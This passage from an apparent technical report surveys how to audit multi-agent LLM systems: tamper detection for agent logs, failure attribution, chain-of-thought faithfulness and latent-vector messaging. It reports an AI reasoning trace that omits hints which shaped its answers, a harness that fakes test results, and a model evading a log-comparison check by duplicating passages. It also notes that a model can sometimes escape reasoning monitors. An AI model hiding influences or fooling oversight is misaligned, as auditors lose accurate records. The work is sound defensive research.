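The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answer and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written each passage. In one run, for example, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. The program counted the tool output as support and the agent's message as only a claim. By this rule, 69% of Claude's citations had support, but Claude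 had labeled 87% as supported. The figures were 48% and 94% for DeepSeek, and 41% and 96% for Gemini. Even this rule was generous, because the harness had also recorded the tool outputs.

For the alteration test, the researchers changed one place in each of 115 logs by removing a passage, rewriting one or adding an invented one. They improved the script that made the changes until a Claude model could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side, though a DeepSeek model still did slightly better than chance. Each reader then saw one version at a time. Three people judged every copy, and the majority judgment was used.

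| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but raised the most false alarms. If one log in ten had been altered, under 20% of Gemini's alarms would be correct, compared with about 50% of Claude's and 30% of the human majority's. The size of the alteration made no difference to Claude's detection rate.

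The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the logs from the false-writing test were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It called all 14 logs with an invented paragraph unfaithful, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it cited the invented paragraph as the agent's report every time. DeepSeek called 11 of the 14 logs with an invented paragraph unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones, so its answers did not distinguish between the two.

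### Comparing two records of the same run

A reader can check a log against an outside record of the same events. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded events at both points. A logging proxy, a program that all traffic with the model had to pass through, saved every request and reply. Another program recorded each process that started, its exit code (a number returned when a program finishes, which can show whether a test failed), and each file that changed. The outside record also had its own hash chain and a public timestamp. In the GPT-5.5 runs, separate database accounts prevented the harness from writing to these parts of the record. In the earlier runs, a harness could have added false entries to them, although none of the five did.

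The comparison splits both records into passages, each a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool output. If L is the set of passages in the harness's log and O the set in the outside record, then

omissions = O \ L, and additions = L \ O

where O \ L means everything in O that is missing from L. A rewritten passage appears in both results, the original as an omission and the new version as an addition. Some harnesses legitimately write text of their own into the log, so the researchers also had to list exemptions for each format. A missing exemption causes false alarms, and one that is too broad can hide a real addition.

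The comparison found every missing reply and every invented paragraph in the 28 false logs from aider. The other tests used single alterations like those the readers had seen.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged as having additions |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the program could also see the original |
| New logs from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
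| Runs with GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The two remaining harnesses with GPT-5.5, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate in the second row is disputable. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 unaltered logs, nearly a third. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output in a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers had an exemption for this in one format and extended it to two others after reading the new logs. The extension is reasonable, but it can't be fairly tested on the logs it was written to fit.

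The third row is much better evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs took place. To check that the rules were strict enough to catch mismatches, they also compared 199 unaltered logs with the outside record of a different task, and the program flagged all of them. The program raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%, and the 84 runs covered only fourteen tasks.

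"No false alarm" here refers to additions. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. It missed four other logs with the same fault. The count of 52 in the last row includes a correction the researchers made afterwards. Their planned script could not properly read one harness's database export and found only three of its eight omissions. They found all eight after decoding the export.

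The outside record need not take much storage or add much delay. It needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, and most of that was a copy of the logs. It actually took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call.

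Models were not much better at naming the fault when they were given the outside record to read. In the first set of runs, it changed how often the three models named the fault by two percentage points or less, and on the runs with GPT-5.5, Claude did six points worse with it. The researchers did not ask the models to look for alterations with both records in front of them, so the study doesn't show that a program is better than a reader at that task.

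### Where the outside record is blind

Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the outside record, and asked it to get one invented passage past the comparison in each of 100 logs. It tried new text 65 times and failed every time. In the other 35 attempts it repeated a genuine passage in the wrong place, and all 35 passed because the comparison uses sets, which don't record how often something occurs. If a test passed once and the log lists the success twice, L \ O is still empty. After the first 50 attempts, they changed the rule so that each passage in the outside record could match only one in the log, with an exception for tool outputs. The changed rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

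A harness can also give the model and the log the same false text. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness replace the output of any failing test with a success message before either the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false message too, so its record matched the log. The false message occurred in 11 of the runs, and checking the exit codes revealed it in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. This check would not catch a false address in a customer database, because there would be no exit code to compare it with.

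The comparison also does not check the prompts that the harness writes, because no other party has a record of them before they are sent. A change to the last tool output can be detected only if the altered output contradicts the exit code. A harness with a second connection to a model could bypass the proxy, so the researchers blocked every other route out of the test environment in the main GPT-5.5 runs.

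The largest remaining gap is that the operator of the proxy can rewrite its records. The model provider may have another copy. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside record exactly. For the two remaining harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An auditor who plans to rely on such copies should find out beforehand what the provider keeps and for how long.

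### From one agent to several

All of these experiments used a single agent working on code. The comparison would plausibly also work for messages between agents, but this is an inference. Every agent has to call a model, so a proxy would record the email assignment when the orchestrator's model wrote it and again when it entered the email agent's context. An auditor could then compare each agent's log with the proxy's record for that agent, as in the experiments.

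Matching what one agent sent with what another received would be harder, because the comparison looks for identical text and a harness may shorten a message or combine it with others before the next model receives it. The proxy would also miss data that ordinary programs exchange without calling a model. When the records agent saved Hale's note, for example, the proxy would have recorded the instruction to save it, but not whether the memory stored the right text. If three companies supplied the agents, each would also run its own proxy, so each would control the outside records meant to check it.

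PeerReview would fill this gap, because the recipient of each message becomes a second, independent source for it. The shop could use proxies to check each agent's model calls and signed receipts to check the messages between agents. It could also treat the shared memory as a party that signs its answers. On Monday the memory would have signed a list containing notes 17 and 21, and the email agent would have kept the signature. If somebody later removed note 17 from the memory's log, the email agent's copy would expose the change, unless the same person could alter both. Dai and colleagues did not test this combination. It would also not catch a false statement that both sides passed on honestly. If the records agent had saved the wrong address, the sender and the recipient would both have signed for it, and their logs would agree.

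## Manual and automated checks that find the responsible component

Even when logs are complete and accurate, someone has to read them, compare them with the rules and work out which step caused the failure to find the component at fault. People can do this by hand for one email, but for thousands of refunds they have to choose which logs to read. Researchers have also tested whether language models can read the logs instead.

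### A manual check of the refund system

A manual check is a person's examination of logs, memory or configuration, either of a sample or after an incident. Two or three people could check the shop's refund system like this:

1. Before opening any log, write down the rules and what would count as breaking each one.
2. Copy the logs, the memory and the configuration, and stop automatic deletion, because the memory may change while the team is reading.
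3. Draw the sample from a list that the agents did not write, such as the bank's list of refunds. A refund with no log at all can then still come up.
4. Have two people read each transcript separately. For every finding, they note the rule, the passage that supports it and whether they are sure.
5. Look through the memory itself. Check whose note each one is, which task wrote it and whether it should still exist. Then repeat some typical searches and count how many return another customer's notes.
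6. Compare the running configuration with the published description, including the models, instructions, tools and permissions, and the stores that each component can read.
7. Interview the engineer who set up the memory and the staff who approve emails. Ask what they do in practice, then look for a record that confirms it.

Step 5 could have exposed the shop's fault before anybody complained, because a search for "lamp refund" returned Tom Hale's note along with Dana Reyes's. Interviews can reveal facts that no log contains, such as staff approving emails without looking at the address. But people may misremember or protect themselves, so their answers are mainly useful as leads.

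Reading takes most of the time in a manual check. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts look for the decisive error in 184 failed runs. The work took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the unsure cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's remaining answers. A small team could copy this method for step 4.

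### How many logs to read

Suppose somebody has altered a share p of the logs, and a reader recognises an altered log with probability d. Each randomly drawn log then has a probability pd of exposing an alteration. The chance P of finding at least one in n logs is

P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ, so n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − pd), rounded up

If 1% of logs are altered, a reader who catches every altered log (d = 1) must check 299 logs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The three-person majority in Dai and colleagues' test (d = 0.37, with 10% false alarms) would have to check 809. It would raise about 0.10 × 0.99 × 809 ≈ 80 false alarms and about three correct ones. Three people would read each log, for a total of 2,427 readings.

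The formula assumes a very large collection of logs. If the shop has only 1,000 logs and ten are altered, a perfect reader needs to check 258. The formula also assumes that every alteration is equally easy to recognise. A larger sample will not help find alterations that are impossible to spot from the log alone.

A fault can exist even if a check finds no cases of it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a search of 600 agent runs for one kind of conflict over shared data. The search found no cases, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.61%. Detecting rare faults takes much larger samples than detecting common ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), samples of 50 failed runs were enough to find all 11 broader types of failure but only 81% of the 26 detailed types. Finding 99% of the detailed types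 took 2,000 runs.

A team should sample at random if it wants to know how often something happens or doesn't yet know what kind of fault to look for. Selecting by risk finds harmful cases faster. The shop could pull every email whose address differs from the customer's record, every search that returned two customers' notes, and every run with a gap in its log. Because the team picked these cases for looking suspicious, it can't use the share of faults among them to estimate the share among refunds in general. A team with limited time should therefore divide it between the two kinds of sample.

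If there are too many logs for people to read, the team can have a model screen them first, as investigators of the July 2026 incident did. If 100 of 10,000 logs were altered, a model with Claude Sonnet 5's rates from the same test (49% detected, 5% false alarms) would flag about 544 logs, 49 of them altered. People would have far less to read, but the other 51 altered logs would go unflagged. The team can discover such misses only by also reading a random sample of the unflagged logs.

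In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled failures in 1,828 runs, and two people then checked 45 of those runs. In 11 of them, they found a total of 21 failures the model had missed, but both people found only five of the same ones. If each person had found 13, the usual estimate from two overlapping lists would be 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34 failures missed by the model, including about 13 that neither person found.

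### Testing a cause by running the task again

The email tool acted last on Monday, so its entry is the last in a log sorted by time. But it sent the draft unchanged, and any other mail program would have sent it with the same address.

The most visible error can be equally misleading. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, the web agent retrieved a file with the wrong date, which led to the wrong answer. The evidence that the file was wrong appeared only at step 11. A small model instead blamed a code failure at step 6.

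To compare drafts with and without Hale's note, the team restores the situation just before the email agent wrote, removes the note from the search results and lets the agent write again. The model version, instructions and settings must stay the same, and a dummy email tool should collect the drafts so that no customer receives them. After 20 drafts with each set of notes, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

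| Notes given to the email agent | Drafts with another customer's address |
|---|---|
| Hale's and Reyes's, as on Monday | 14 of 20 |
| Reyes's only | 0 of 20 |
| Reyes's and a third customer's | 13 of 20 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that Hale's note made the difference, although by the sampling formula, zero errors in 20 runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. The last row shows that the agent sometimes takes the address from any stray note it receives, not just Hale's. Filtering searches by customer would therefore solve the problem, but deleting Hale's note would not.

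The team also has to be careful about what it removes. Without the orchestrator's assignment, Reyes would not have received Hale's address, but she would not have received a confirmation either. The team can run a better test by replacing a wrong action with a correct one and checking whether the whole task then succeeds.

### How often models find the right step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used this idea to define a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The action is a decisive error if

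Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest counts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this choice as a benchmark convention. The definition does not imply that the earliest error is the worst or the easiest to prevent.

The Who&When benchmark contains the 184 failed runs that the experts had read, from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, step by step until it saw an error, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2%. On the short logs from automatically generated systems, reading everything at once found the right step in about 13% of runs, compared with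 19% for random guessing. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the right step.

The models were more useful for spotting patterns across runs. In the logs from Magentic-One, the only hand-built system in the benchmark, every method identified which agent made the most decisive errors overall. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which component to improve first, but Reyes's complaint concerns a single run.

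The scores were low partly because the logs left out the inputs each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When runs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, and recorded every input and each system's configuration. Their log-reading program found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the configuration data. This supports recording the notes that a memory search returns, because those notes are part of the email agent's input.

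Letting a program re-run the system from a suspect step raised the share only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, where a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. The researchers found 52% of the errors that occurred in the last third of its runs but only 8% of those in the first third.

*AgenTracer* addressed the shortage of labelled examples. The researchers used a model to correct each failed run one step at a time, starting from the first, until a correction led to success, and they labelled that step as the cause. They also inserted errors into successful runs, so the faulty step was known in advance. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples. Some labels from the failed runs may be wrong, because if the correction to the true cause is poor, a later step may get the label.

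*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tests newer models. A program starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and names, back through the log. A model then reads the selected steps and a short overview of the run. In the table, "answer supplied" means the model was given the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator often doesn't have.

| Test | Reader | Answer supplied | Right component | Right step |
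|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each score | In half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | AgenTracer's trained model | Yes | about 69% | about 36% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant | Program that can re-run the system | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Better models account for much of the progress. Given the whole log at once and the task's correct answer, GPT-4o found the right step in roughly 10% of the Who&When runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28%. Using CoLFA to select steps raised Claude's score to 46%, about two points more than the best competing method, at a much lower cost. Long logs remain difficult. CoLFA came within five steps of the right one in only about a third of LongRCA's 1,140 failed runs, which average 156 steps.

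### Sorting failures into types

After finding the step that failed, an investigator still needs to identify the kind of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 failure types developed from 150 runs with the help of six expert annotators. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification; poor coordination, such as an agent ignoring another's input; and failures to check the result. The paper's data set covers more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks.

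People can apply the list quite consistently. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on generating errors that is unrelated to the tool-checking program of the same name, reports MAST agreement scores of 0.88 between people and 0.77 between people and a model. These scores use Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model was 94% accurate when measured against the experts. Agreement about the cause seems harder to reach. On a similar scale, the TraceElephant annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

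MAST leaves out many failures that engineers meet in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected cases from software projects on GitHub and classified 39 of 50 randomly chosen ones as not fitting any MAST type. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists further types that arise when each agent keeps its own private information, such as when an agent has the required ability but the others never discover it. Engineers who use MAST as a checklist should therefore include an "other" category.

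### Dividing responsibility with Audita

Suppose the shop's memory had returned two notes with Hale's address. If the email agent would have copied the address from either one, removing a single note would change nothing, and the re-run test would clear both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method for such cases, designed for groups of robots and AI agents. Every component signs its messages, and each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. After an accident, the program works backwards in three stages:

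1. It discards messages whose effects never reached the harmful event, such as a command that a safety lock blocked.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. A required action that nobody took, such as an emergency stop, can also belong to such a set.
3. It re-runs the event with the change and reports a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin set beforehand.

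Each cause receives a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of messages to remove, and W is a set of other events that the program must hold fixed for the removal to make a difference. A component gets the highest grade of any cause in which it took part. If Hale's note alone caused the error, the search that returned it gets 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If two searches had each returned a note sufficient to cause the error, each search would get 1/2. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

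At the shop, the orchestrator's assignment would also get a 1, because there would have been no email without it. Audita therefore finds a component culpable only if it both helped to cause the harm and broke a registered rule, which would clear the orchestrator. The email agent would be culpable if a rule required it to use only the right customer's notes, and the memory would be culpable if the rule instead required it to filter its results. In Du and Chen's tests, changing the rules but not the facts changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases.

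Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The system can be re-run exactly, with the same model and settings. For a model on a provider's servers, Audita can offer only statistical evidence from repeated runs.
- Components influence one another only through recorded messages. An unrecorded memory search would break this assumption.
- Nobody steals a signing key. This offers little protection if the shop itself holds all the keys.

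Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that a component that followed its rules is never found culpable, even if others arrange for its message to cause the harm. If somebody deletes evidence, the report shows a gap and does not clear the person or component responsible. They also prove that no check based on the record alone can both clear every rule-abiding agent and catch every harmful wrong answer, because an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake.

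The researchers tested Audita on agents solving school mathematics problems and measured error as the distance between the reported and true responsibilities. Audita's error was about 0.16 to 0.17, and a model judge's was 0.589. This comparison gives Audita an advantage, because the researchers calculated the true responsibilities with the same kind of grades that Audita uses, while the judge could name only one culprit. Stronger evidence comes from simulated accidents for which nobody was to blame. The model judges always named someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE", while Audita named nobody in 300 such cases. The judges in these experiments were older open models, so current ones may do better.

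### Where benchmarks differ from investigations

Every run in Who&When, TraceElephant and LongRCA is a known failure, with one component labeled as responsible. In practice, an investigator may only suspect a failure. A model that always identifies a responsible component can score well on these benchmarks, but it will wrongly blame one whenever nothing has failed.

Which component is labelled responsible also depends on the benchmark's conventions. Suppose the member of staff who approved Monday's email had a duty to check the address. Who&When would probably name the memory search, because it was the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. TraceElephant would name the approval, because it assigns responsibility to a checker who misses an error that could still have been corrected. Audita could hold both responsible. Du and Chen calculate that in 58.7% of the Who&When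 runs, a component with a duty to check or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error but was not the one labelled responsible.

Readers disagree even under a single convention. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found some steps that every annotator considered a failure and others that only some annotators did. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges can reach different conclusions from the same inputs and definitions. A report on a real incident should therefore include the disagreements as well as the chosen answer.

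Benchmark runs are also easier to investigate than real cases because nobody has altered the logs or refused to hand them over, and researchers can usually tell whether the task failed by comparing the result with a known correct answer. The refund system did complete its task, in the sense that Reyes got her money and a confirmation.

The experts who labelled Who&When judged which correction would have saved each run by reading, without making the correction and running the system again. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether repairing the steps their program identifies makes the tasks succeed. The shop's team should therefore use the step a model identifies to choose where to read first, then re-run the system with the step corrected to decide whether to change the memory search.

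## Whether recorded text shows how a component decided

Re-running the email agent can show that Tom Hale's note caused it to use the wrong address, but not why it preferred his address when it also had Dana Reyes's. The log may include a stated reason, because many current models write out their reasoning before they act. How much that text explains depends on what else determined the decision.

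### Code, instructions and computation

Some of a component's decision logic is ordinary code. The shop might have a rule that sends every refund above €100 to a member of staff. If the log holds the version of the rule and its input, an investigator can read the rule, run it again on Monday's amount, get the same result and fully explain the choice.

Instructions and settings are the text and numbers that an operator gives a model. The shop can disclose all of them, but they do not determine the outcome. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a less likely one. This is how the email agent could use the wrong address in only 14 of 20 drafts, even though it wrote them all from the same notes.

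The rest is the model's computation, the billions of multiplications that turn its context into those probabilities. Ordinary logs do not record these multiplications. A complete record would be a very long list of numbers, and an investigator could not tell just by reading it that the agent took the address from the newer note.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, might fill this gap. Researchers call it faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways it can be unfaithful:

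- The model has already settled on an answer, and the text justifies it afterwards.
- The model needs the extra steps to reach its answer, but the words do not describe what it computed during them.
- The choice of words carries hidden information that an ordinary reader would not notice.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Anthropic tested the first kind in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and inserted six types of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a reason for an investigator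 to trust an explanation more.

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. In a similar test with other cues, Chua and Evans (2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cues' influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This makes tracing harder, because a stray note with a plausible address probably looks helpful.

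Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Three methods of grading the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

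Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard benchmark questions with no hints added and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting each with different reasoning. Reasoning models did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

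Even a good score on such tests would not establish that recorded text shows how a component decided. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the view that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

### What a reader can still learn from the reasoning

Reasoning text can be useful without being faithful in every step. One way to measure its usefulness is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when reasoning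 text replaced the explanations written for users.

A related measure is monitorability, which is how well a reader can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that monitorability was lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the record of a task and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, OpenAI adds something to the input, such as a hint, and the second model has to determine whether it influenced the answer. In others, the second model has to identify the steps of a solution or predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It sees only Astra's reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

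Readers who saw the reasoning did substantially better than readers who saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less of it, and more often wrote almost none or none at all. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared texts of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tests, including one that added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion.

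On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Young found the opposite pattern. A keyword search detected acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A log should keep both the reasoning and the final answer, because either may mention an influence that the other omits.

A decision can also be complex even when the reasoning field is empty. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. It also found that Astra has more control over its reasoning text and can sometimes escape detection when told to try.

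OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they are hard to compare with other companies' figures. Davies and Bearman compared disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that the three use different tests, most of which are private. Google DeepMind has described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than past models, although it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Monitorability has declined at two companies, which is a reason to state the date and model version with any claim about reasoning text.

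### Comparing frequencies

An investigator can re-run a decision with and without one input, as with Hale's note, to get evidence that does not depend on the model's account of the decision. If the input only changes how often each outcome occurs, the investigator needs many more runs to tell that change from chance.

Suppose Reyes makes a borderline application to pay by instalments, and the system refuses it. The log shows that the agent had received a note about Hale's unpaid bill. The shop restores the agent's exact input and runs the decision 200 times with the note and 200 times without it (the numbers are invented).

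| Input | Refusals | Refusals whose reasoning mentions the bill |
|---|---|---|
| With Hale's note | 124 of 200 (62%) | 9 |
| Without Hale's note | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0 |

The refusal rate differs by 22 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for such a difference is

1.96 · √(0.62 · 0.38 / 200 + 0.40 · 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.10

so the note raises the chance of refusal by somewhere between 12 and 32 points. With only 20 runs of each kind the margin would have been about 30 points, and the same difference could easily have been chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 730 runs of each kind.

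The last column can be used to check the reasoning text. Even at the low end of the margin, the note accounts for about 25 of the 124 refusals, yet only 9 mention the bill. So some refusals depended on the note even though their reasoning didn't mention it. OpenAI found the same pattern in the health questions.

The comparison does not show whether Reyes herself would have been approved without the note. Of every 62 refusals with the note, at least 22, or 35%, would have been approvals without it, and the share is higher if the note also turned some refusals into approvals. But the test can't identify which refusals those were. The shop can truthfully tell Reyes that another customer's note made a refusal more likely, but not that she would otherwise have been accepted.

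The test also covers only the inputs that somebody thought to vary, though the model can generate others. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which a model edits an input in a way that should change its answer, and checks whether the answer does change. An investigator could ask the credit agent for such an edit and run the edited input a few hundred times. If the refusal rate doesn't change, the explanation was wrong.

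### When agents exchange vectors

All of this applies only when agents send each other text. In some research systems they exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally, so the log would contain no message a person could read.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. A model normally uses its last internal vector to choose a token, then takes that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, the agent instead adjusts the vector to resemble an ordinary input and feeds it straight back, for up to 80 steps. The system then copies the agent's KV cache, the stored intermediate results from every layer of the model, and places it in front of the next agent's own cache.

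On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text and produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens. The gain in accuracy is less clear. The paper reports average improvements over text of 2.8% and 4.6% for two ways of arranging the agents, but the scores in its tables for the Qwen3 models give average gains of about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points.

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), a small model got about 22 of 65 answers exactly right when working with vectors and 15 when working with text, and its estimated response time was 2.4 seconds with vectors and 3.0 with text. But the agents using vectors transferred an average of 279 megabytes per task. The data transferred in a thousand such tasks would take up about 279 gigabytes, whereas a thousand of Shah and Kathrotia's log records take up half a megabyte.

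Storing the vectors would not be enough, because they mean nothing without the model that produced them. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) divides what an agent passes on into three parts, which would make sensible log fields:

Mᵢ = [Mᵢ₋₁ ; Pᵢ ; Gᵢ]

Mᵢ₋₁ is the memory inherited from earlier agents, Pᵢ comes from the current agent's prompt, and Gᵢ comes from its own unwritten reasoning. For each exchange, a log would have to hold:

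- the vectors, or a hash that points to a stored copy, with the boundaries between the three parts;
- the exact model version, and the number of unwritten reasoning steps;
- any compression that removed part of the memory;
- the position given to each part, because joining two caches involves renumbering them, as *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes;
- any program that translated the vectors, since some of the systems listed in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) connect different models.

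With such a log, the shop could replay the email agent and compare frequencies, but a text search for Hale's address would find nothing. Cutting his note out of the cache would leave traces of it in the later vectors, which the model computed from the earlier ones. To remove the note completely, the shop would have to recompute everything after the point where it came in.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes text from the same context while its vectors go to the next agent. They checked 100 of these texts against the system's final answers to school mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases with a correct answer and contained an error in 18 of the 20 with a wrong one. In one example, an intermediate agent's text wrongly added the price of a toy car to that of a doll, and the final answer contained the same mistake.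 The texts are good leads for finding errors, but they are a second output from the same input, not a translation of the vectors, and in two of the 20 failures the text contained no error.

These systems use small open models. In a milder version of the same change, a single model does more of its work in vectors before it writes anything. Media reports have attributed such a "looped" design to Astra, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it, according to Davies and Bearman. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

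### Whether to log the reasoning

Reasoning text is worth logging because it often contains evidence found nowhere else. The same action can result from an honest mistake or from a misreading that the model wrote out just before acting. Deleting the text because it is sometimes wrong would make investigations harder, and nobody could recover it later.

A log of reasoning can make a decision look explained when it isn't. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made people both better at predicting a model's answers and more confident. Higher confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it, but a fluent rationale that omits what actually influenced the decision could raise confidence alone, and a busy auditor may read no further.

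We can use Young's figures to estimate how likely it is that a note influenced a decision when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a stray note influences half of the decisions in which it appears, and the reasoning never mentions it when it had no influence. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the chance that it still mattered is 38% for a model that acknowledges influences as rarely as the worst model in Young's test, and 9% for one that acknowledges them as often as the best. A mention therefore strongly suggests that the note mattered, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, and how weak depends on the model.

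It is better to log an agent's reasoning but never to accept it as sufficient proof that the agent followed a rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues' practical objections remain, since a provider may forbid logging the reasoning or supply only a summary. The log entry should therefore state which version of the reasoning it holds. It should also keep the original wording next to any paraphrase, because some models' reasoning has drifted from ordinary English. OpenAI has published plain-language versions of its agents' reasoning beside the originals, presumably for this reason.

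### What a decision-logic entry may claim

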